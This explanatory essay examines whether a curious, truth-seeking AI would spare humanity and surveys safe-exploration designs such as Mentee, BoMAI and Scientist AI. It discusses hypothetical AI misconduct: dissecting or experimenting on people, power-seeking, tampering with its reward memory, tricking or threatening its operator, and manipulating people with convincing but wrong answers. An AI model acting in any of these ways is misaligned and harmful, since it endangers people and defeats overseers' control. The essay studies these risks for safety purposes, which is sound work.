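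Musk gave a fuller version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Elon Musk* (2026). He started from xAI's mission to understand the universe. An AI can't understand anything unless it exists, he argued, so it would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also have to seek the truth, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands. It would wonder where humanity was heading, and it could find out only if humanity continued. Musk said the AI would gain very few extra robots or solar cells by wiping people out, and would lose the information associated with humanity.

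Musk told The Economist, in *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), that a maximally truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". He calls this the best goal he can think of, though he says it offers only probabilities. He doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

He made the argument again to the biographer Walter Isaacson on *The Builders*, a podcast launched in October 2026. According to 钛媒体's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese translation of the conversation, he said that a curious AI would want to support people and see what they become. But he also said that a superintelligence probably wouldn't care about us, and would leave us alone as we leave chimpanzees alone in the jungle. These predictions differ because an indifferent AI, unlike a curious one, would have no reason to spare people if it wanted their land.

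Schmidhuber has made a related claim, that curious AIs will be fascinated by life.

The theory of knowledge-seeking agents gives the proposal some support, because an information-seeking agent avoids losing access to anything it could still learn from, and extinction is irreversible. Sparing people might also take few resources. Musk told Patel that Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an AI that could collect all the rest would give up just that fraction by leaving Earth its sunlight. This does not help people while the AI is still confined to Earth and needs local resources to expand. Even so, a far-sighted curious AI would have a reason not to destroy humanity before studying it.

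### Interesting but not free

A curious AI could keep people alive and still treat them badly. Alexander points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. Such an AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. It might also let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

A curious AI might spare some people to use them as a control group. Suppose it wants to measure how a hardship affects people and has 1,000 of them to study. If individual results vary equally in both groups, it gets the most precise estimate by exposing 500 people and sparing 500, which is a standard rule in experimental design. Exposing only 10 would make the variance of its estimate about 25 times as large. The formula for expected information gain includes no penalty for the suffering of the 500, so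 the AI would be indifferent between two equally informative ways of treating people.

When Patel raised the comparison with chimpanzees, Musk replied that people could exterminate them but have set aside protected zones instead. However, people have reasons besides curiosity to protect chimpanzees, including affection and moral concern. Curiosity has also led people to experiment on them in laboratories.

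Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best people could hope for. Musk answered that an AI "with the right values" would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would emphasise this to Grok. He also told The Economist that developers should try to make AI care about humanity and want people to be happy. Those values would give people some protection even if the AI found them boring, but this protection would come from its concern for people rather than its curiosity.

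Seeking the truth doesn't produce that concern either. Patel observed that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so someone can be rigorous about physics and still serve terrible ends. Musk replied that scientists who are stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't show that understanding nature makes an agent kind.

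xAI has described its purpose as speeding up human scientific discovery and advancing a collective understanding of the universe. If the goal is for people to understand the universe, the AI needs people as learners, which is a better reason to keep them than their value as specimens. In his interviews, however, Musk usually talks about intelligence in general. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, notes that if any mind's understanding will do, the mission doesn't require people at all.

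### Watching or experimenting

An AI that sought to understand people might still not leave their society intact. Alexander suggests that it could learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people to find the basic principles, then running simulations. Similarly, the information-seeking agent in the earlier example of the lamp with two switches learned nothing until it flipped one.

Musk's question about where humanity will go is harder to answer by experiment. An AI that wanted to know what people would do if left alone would spoil the answer by interfering, so it would have a reason to leave some people undisturbed, perhaps for a very long time.

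How people behave when left alone is only one of many questions about them, and an information-seeking agent would rank it by how much it expected to learn from the answer. Mowshowitz doubts that leaving people alone to see what happens would be the best way for an AI to get interesting results. The AI could also watch one group and experiment on the rest.

Simulations can't fully replace people. A simulation would repeat any mistake in the AI's understanding of people, so the AI would need real people to check it against. But Alexander predicts that the AI would scan everyone and then vaporise the originals, and a sufficiently complete scan would remove most of the need to check. The proposal therefore becomes less safe as the AI's instruments and knowledge of people improve.

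### More informative uses of the same matter

Musk compares people with rocks and with identical robots, and people are clearly more interesting than either. But an AI trying to learn as much as possible would compare people with every other use of the same matter and energy. Patel suggested to Musk that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that a few more copies of the same robot would add very little. Patel then suggested a million different kinds of robot, and Mowshowitz also asks why the AI wouldn't make its machines different from one another. Alexander wonders whether intelligent lizard-people might be more interesting than humans.

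A better argument than Musk's is that an AI could learn more from people than from robots it had designed. An ideal agent learns nothing from the output of a program it chose. Similarly, an AI that already understood physics and had designed every detail of its robots would find few surprises in them. People's bodies and cultures contain evidence of a long history that the AI didn't create. But a real AI has limited computing power, so it could still learn from watching its own inventions.

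The AI could also get outside information from physics experiments, which can reveal facts that it didn't create, just as studying people can. In Alexander's scenario, it eventually takes Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator.

People also have a lot in common, and the AI would learn less about what they share from each additional person. Suppose it wants to know the average of some human trait, and starts out knowing how widely the trait varies but nothing about the average. Measuring one more person after the first thousand gives it about 0.0007 bits of information. After eight billion people, one more gives it less than a ten-billionth of a bit. The AI could also learn from each person's unique memories and habits, but curiosity would still give it a much stronger reason to keep a varied sample of people than to keep everyone.

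The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general objection: a superintelligence that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people aren't an especially efficient way to produce truths. This argument appears in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

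Sparing Earth would take only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, but this doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. A pure knowledge-seeker doesn't ignore small gains, so it would use even that energy differently if it learned more by doing so. For it to keep people alive and free, they would have to be the most informative use of the resources they consume, and more informative free than captive. Musk hasn't shown that either condition holds, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't prove the opposite.

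### When the AI has learned enough

People might be the best thing to study at first but not later. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally raised colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

An agent whose prior has finite entropy can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total, so its interest in people must eventually fade. Under Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, an AI would similarly stay fascinated by life only as long as studying life kept improving its model.

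This could matter even if people never became completely predictable. Suppose that studying a free humanity at first teaches the AI 1,000 times as much per year as the best alternative use of Earth, and that this advantage halves every century. The advantage would be gone in just under 1,000 years, and an AI that discounted later knowledge would then do best to switch to the alternative.

Musk argues that humanity will keep developing, so there will always be something new to see. That would give the AI a reason to spare people if they kept producing things it couldn't foresee but could learn from. However, he also imagines machine intelligence outweighing biological intelligence by a million to one, and a larger gap might let the AI understand us sooner. Some human behaviour might stay unpredictable because it depends on chance, but that wouldn't hold an information-seeking agent's interest.

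### Which kind of curiosity?

Alexander's other main objection is that developers don't know how to give an AI the kind of curiosity they want. They can reward it for acting curious, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. He imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to value complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could reach that goal by emptying the solar system, which would leave nothing to be unsure about.

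Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's question of where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". These two examples don't apply to an agent rewarded for information gain, because it would lose a source of information by destroying people. They do apply to an agent rewarded for being certain about the current state of the world. Alexander also suggests that some definitions of complexity would make random noise more interesting than people, which is the noisy-TV problem on a large scale. The danger to people therefore depends on which reward the AI has actually learned to pursue:

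| What the AI values | Why it might keep people | What it might prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | They are hard to predict | Random noise |
| Information gain | They can still teach it something | More informative experiments |
| Learning progress | Its model of them is still improving | Puzzles that it sets itself |
| Certainty about the current state | No direct reason | An empty solar system |

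Alexander gives another example, in which the AI is curious only about things that already exist. It might stop people from having children, since new children would not interest it and would only complicate matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares see early evidence of the training problem in Grok. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows that an instruction can have very bad unintended results, but it doesn't test curiosity, because the instruction concerned which claims Grok should make rather than what it should want to learn.

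Another reason Musk preferred curiosity to morality was his fear that an AI taught what is good might flip and pursue the opposite, which is called the Waluigi effect. Alexander doubts that the effect is common, and notes that if goals can flip, a curious AI could also flip and come to prefer moon dust to people.

Alexander would rather have developers build an AI that follows orders. Musk could tell such an AI to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If he made curiosity its basic goal, he might not be able to change that goal later. Alexander considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but not a sufficient safety plan.

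### Would a superintelligence be curious at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares also question whether a superintelligence would value knowledge for its own sake. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement, they respond to the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to enjoy discovery. The hope has some basis, since a mind that never investigated anything would miss facts it needed.

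They agree that a capable mind must investigate, but argue that it can do so by calculating how much an answer would help it achieve its other goals, as the agent in I. J. Good's theorem does.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind that calculates what to investigate need not miss discoveries nobody could have foreseen, such as treasure that a curious person finds by digging up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason. It could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth a look. It might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort. It could also adjust this policy much faster than evolution adjusts human curiosity, which took shape long before science existed. They note that the mathematical explanation of lightning often bores students, though it is far more useful than a story about Thor.

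A superintelligence that wasn't already curious would have no reason to make itself curious. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. If it began to value discovery for its own sake, it would use some of its resources on discoveries that didn't help it make cubes, which would be a loss by its present standards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors, which wouldn't make you any better at buying groceries.

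An AI like this would study people only while the results were useful for something else. In another of their examples, a superintelligence wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying different kinds to find the best one. Once further improvements are too small to matter, it uses the remaining galaxies to make that cheesecake over and over.

The argument is convincing against the idea that curiosity will appear by itself, but weaker against Musk, who wants to build it in deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle have almost any human-like value if its designers knew how to instill it. They also say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own desires about information, though these probably wouldn't match human curiosity, and that even an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace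 it with a more efficient calculation.

Whether an AI would replace its curiosity with a better method depends on what the curiosity is for. If it is only a habit that helps the AI with other goals, replacing it makes sense. A curiosity bonus that helps a language model solve problems might produce a habit of this kind. An AI whose final goal is knowledge might adopt a better way of exploring, but like an AI that wants titanium cubes, it would have no reason to give up its goal.

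In practice, training might give an AI curiosity as one value among several. The AI might then keep its curiosity, weaken it or trade it away, depending on how strong its other values were and whether it could change itself. The argument that curiosity isn't convergent doesn't show which it would do.

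## Can an agent's curiosity be limited so that it explores safely?

A designer who doesn't trust curiosity as a goal can still use it to guide exploration. An agent can calculate how much it would learn from an action and then leave the action to a person, or it can act on the result only for a short time. The designs below all use information gain to find where learning is possible, but they differ in who explores and how far ahead the agent plans.

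### Exploring only when there is enough to learn

A Bayesian agent that seeks reward may stop exploring once its current strategy seems good enough. Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp agent corrects this by alternating between seeking reward and seeking information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent as having a threshold, εₜ, that shrinks toward zero as time t passes. If the best plan for learning has an expected information gain above εₜ, the agent follows that plan for a stretch of steps. Otherwise, it takes one step toward reward and checks again.

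A stretch lasts until the rewards after it carry at most a fraction εₜ of the total weight. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the previous step's and εₜ is 0.05, a stretch lasts 299 steps.

This exploration fades because the agent can't expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior. Suppose the entropy is 20 bits and the threshold has fallen to 0.05. Every stretch so far began with an expected gain of more than 0.05 bits, so on average there have been at most 400 stretches, or 119,600 steps. That is about 1% of the agent's life if it has lived for ten million steps. More generally, the average number of exploring steps up to time t is at most

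(entropy of the prior × length of a stretch) / εₜ.

If the threshold falls slowly enough, this grows more slowly than t, and the share of time spent exploring approaches zero. The limit is only an average across possible worlds, so if the agent gave the true world a prior probability of one in a thousand, the limit for that world alone is a thousand times as high.

Inq, the other reward-seeking agent of this kind, never commits itself to a whole stretch. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length m, including ones it could have begun a few steps earlier. Cohen and colleagues set the probability of following any one of them at

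min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G},

where G is the information the agent expected to gain from the expedition at its start, and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits one-step expeditions to half of all steps, two-step expeditions to a sixth and ten-step expeditions to 1 in 110.

Because Inq makes a new decision at every step, its chance of choosing the same three-step expedition three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. This may waste some exploration, but an agent that had to finish every long expedition would keep giving up large amounts of reward.

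Inq's probability of exploring shrinks toward zero as the expected gain from every expedition does, but exploration need not stop. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times in its first million steps, and it will always explore again eventually.

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible world at random, according to its probability, and acts as if that world were real. All three did about equally well at finding a source of reward on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent moved at random whenever the world it had picked placed the reward too far away to plan for.

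Those grids had no traps. In a dangerous world, both Inq and BayesExp end up destroyed or incapacitated. They also explore most when they know least and are therefore least able to recognise a danger.

### Handing control to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem about destruction. Mentee calculates how much it would learn by exploring but leaves the exploring to a mentor, which could be a person or an older program that people trust. When the mentor is not in control, Mentee takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

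Mentee can learn two things from the mentor's actions: which environment it is in and how the mentor behaves. Let G(m, k) be the information that, k steps ago, it expected to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. The probability that it hands over control at the current step is

p = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, η · G(m, k)/m},

where m runs over all whole numbers from 1 upward and k runs from 0 to m − 1. Including earlier expectations gives a session that seemed worthwhile when it began some chance of continuing to the end.

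Suppose Mentee has long expected the mentor's next step to reveal 1 bit of information and later steps to reveal nothing. With η = 0.1, it hands control to the mentor with a probability of 6.4% per step. If it expected only 0.1 bits, the probability would be 0.64%.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, Mentee's chance of handing over control falls to zero and its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same situation. The proofs assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that its priors have finite entropy, and that it doesn't become more and more farsighted.

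The reasoning is that the amount of information is finite, so the mentor has less and less to teach. Mentee can then predict accurately what would happen if it acted as the mentor does. If its own plans kept earning less than that, it would notice and change them. It can also do better than the mentor.

Like asymptotic optimality, the second guarantee concerns only what is possible from the agent's current situation, so it would still hold if Mentee had already fallen into a trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee might still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has learned.

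Mentee's test environment was a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever after. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times in four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points). Its main handicap was that the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser, and it was slow to return.

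This test shows that the method can work with a weak mentor, but the mentor was weak only at finding rewards. It knew about every trap, and Mentee's hypotheses included one that described the mentor's behavior exactly. A test with a mentor that was sometimes wrong about the dangers would be harder and more realistic.

A supervisor who only blocked dangerous actions would interrupt the agent less. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this arrangement if the supervisor could recognise every danger in time, but they doubt that people could do so in complicated environments. A person might fail to see the danger when an agent began an elaborate and disastrous series of actions, even if the person might never carry out that series themselves because it would be unfamiliar.

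Information gain affects only how often Mentee calls the mentor. Unlike a knowledge-seeker, Mentee doesn't choose actions to increase information gain. It also plans as if it will stay in control, so in theory it has no reason to seek out the mentor or to avoid handing over control. A trained agent might differ, since it could learn from experience that handing over control reduces its reward.

### Short episodes in a sealed room

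Mentee pursues reward far into the future, while an earlier design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), limits how far ahead the agent looks. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, put the agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator goes to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

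BoMAI cares only about reward in the current episode. Before each one, it calculates the information, G, that it expects to gain if a human mentor chooses all its actions. The mentor takes over for the whole episode with probability

p = min{1, η · G}.

With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 4 bits gives the mentor a 40% chance of taking over, so BoMAI's expected learning from the mentor is 40% of 4 bits, or 1.6 bits. If the expected gain falls to 0.4 bits, the chance is 4% and the expected learning is only 0.016 bits. Expected learning from the mentor is therefore proportional to the square of the mentor's probability of taking over, as long as that probability is below 1. Since the total information is finite, Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared probabilities is also finite.

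This means, roughly, that the probability in episode i falls faster than 1/√i. If it were exactly 1/√i, the agent would need the mentor about 200 times in the first 10,000 episodes and 2,000 times in the first million. As with Mentee, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor.

The argument is that BoMAI won't seek power outside the room, however well it understands how to get it, because that power would be useless to it. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about.

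However, BoMAI has to learn this. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the true one.

Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior, multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by c^ℓ, where c is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the hypothesis needs to simulate events during an episode. With c = 1/2, ten extra memory cells reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the current episode's reward should need extra memory, because it involves simulating the outside world as well as the room.

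The result is that BoMAI probably becomes, and then remains, indifferent to power outside the room. It depends on these assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that would make outside power useful needs more memory than the truth does.
- The penalty on memory is severe enough.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

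The assumption about memory is the least certain. Cohen and colleagues support it with their finding that memory use rose with environment size among the better programs on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, but that finding is only loosely related to the claim they need.

The result also guarantees nothing definite about BoMAI's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect, plausibly but without proof, that it will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it understands the outside world well enough to make plans there. A severe penalty could also delay the other guarantees, because an accurate model of the room needs memory too. If that model needs 1,000 cells, setting c to 1/2 multiplies its weight by 2^(−1,000), and the proven limit on how often BoMAI calls the mentor rises as the true model's weight falls.

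Within the room, BoMAI still has reasons to influence the operator, because it benefits from giving convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, since people could discover the mistakes and improve the procedure. But a convincing wrong answer about a drug could hurt patients even if the agent had no incentive to hurt anyone.

BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

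### A predictor that suggests experiments

BoMAI is still an agent that pursues reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate what an experiment could reveal without aiming to have it performed. They list knowledge of the environment among the instrumental goals that could make an AI agent dangerous, so they try to separate understanding from the pursuit of goals.

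Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the available data and assign each theory a probability. An inference machine would then use all the theories together to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. The system would train on a fixed set of data and could improve its training score only by adjusting its internal settings. Each question would start a fresh run with no memory of earlier runs.

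Scientist AI would choose experiments by their expected information gain, as a knowledge-seeking agent does, but people would perform them and add the results to the data. Because nobody could list every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate program to generate informative ones. Another copy of Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block any experiment that seemed too dangerous or unethical.

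Suppose the system estimates that one experiment would yield 2 bits of information and another would yield 5. A knowledge-seeking agent would try to run the second, but Scientist AI would have no incentive to, because its training rewards accurate probabilities rather than new information.

How designers define accuracy matters a lot. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions could benefit from making the world more predictable. The agents that froze moving objects so that they would always know the objects' positions did something similar.

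A prediction can also change what it predicts. Forecasting that a bank will fail might cause it to fail, and forecasting that it will survive might save it, so either forecast could turn out to be correct. An AI with a hidden goal could choose whichever one served that goal. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, because that question has only one correct answer.

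They also consider an AI that designs an experiment to tamper with the source of its information gain. They would exclude such tampering from the permitted experiments and ask the AI to reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations can't affect. These precautions seem sensible, but someone has to describe in advance what counts as tampering.

Someone could also build an agent from Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carrying out the answers, and reporting the results in the next question. Even a single request for a plan could bring back instrumental goals, because a plan that is likely to succeed may include removing obstacles.

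Bengio and colleagues think a hidden goal is unlikely to arise by itself, since it would make a theory longer and so less probable, but they say this needs more research. One reason for doubt is that a goal might add little length to a theory that already contains a detailed model of people who pursue goals.

### Which drives remain?

The table compares the designs with the drives described in earlier sections.

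| Design | Dangerous exploration | Survival and resources | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp and Inq | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Mentee | The mentor explores, but the agent's own plans can still fail | Remains | Remains |
| BoMAI | The mentor explores, inside the room | No use for outside power in the long run, under the assumptions | Can still manipulate the operator |
| Scientist AI | People experiment, after a safety check | Absent if the system has no goals | Restricted by how people phrase the question |

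Mentee's curiosity gives it no reason to gather resources, but its pursuit of reward does. It plans over a long horizon, so survival, more resources and control over its own reward would all be useful to it. Making an agent explore safely doesn't change the goals it uses its knowledge to pursue.

A short horizon does change this. In the example with the readers, an agent with 11-step episodes would gain nothing by building equipment. But a short horizon also removes a reason for caution, because the agent ignores any damage that appears after the current episode. BoMAI therefore needs its walls and its mentor as well as its short episodes.

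The same applies to how people use Scientist AI. If they ask for the most informative single experiment, building a new instrument scores zero, because it reveals nothing until someone uses it. But the most informative ten-year research programme may start with acquiring a lot of equipment. Scientist AI still wouldn't want the equipment, but people who followed its advice would acquire it for the same reason a far-sighted knowledge-seeking agent would.

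All of these restrictions leave some things unknown. In the earlier example of a dangerous experiment, the agent would end up with 10 bits instead of 13 if a mentor refused to perform the experiment or a safety check blocked it. Giving up those 3 bits seems reasonable when the experiment has a 20% chance of destroying the agent, and more so if it could hurt people.

The loss is harder to judge when nobody knows what the forbidden experiments would show. Mentee's guarantee holds even if the agent learns nothing about what its mentor never tries. BoMAI can't run an experiment in the outside world during an episode, and it has no reason to suggest one that would increase its reward only in a later episode, unless the operator rewards the suggestion immediately.

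Scientist AI could consider a much wider range of experiments, but it would have to wait for people to perform them. If this slowed research, users would be tempted to connect it to an automated laboratory and let it choose each experiment based on the last result. It would then learn faster, but it would also be much closer to the kind of agent Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.
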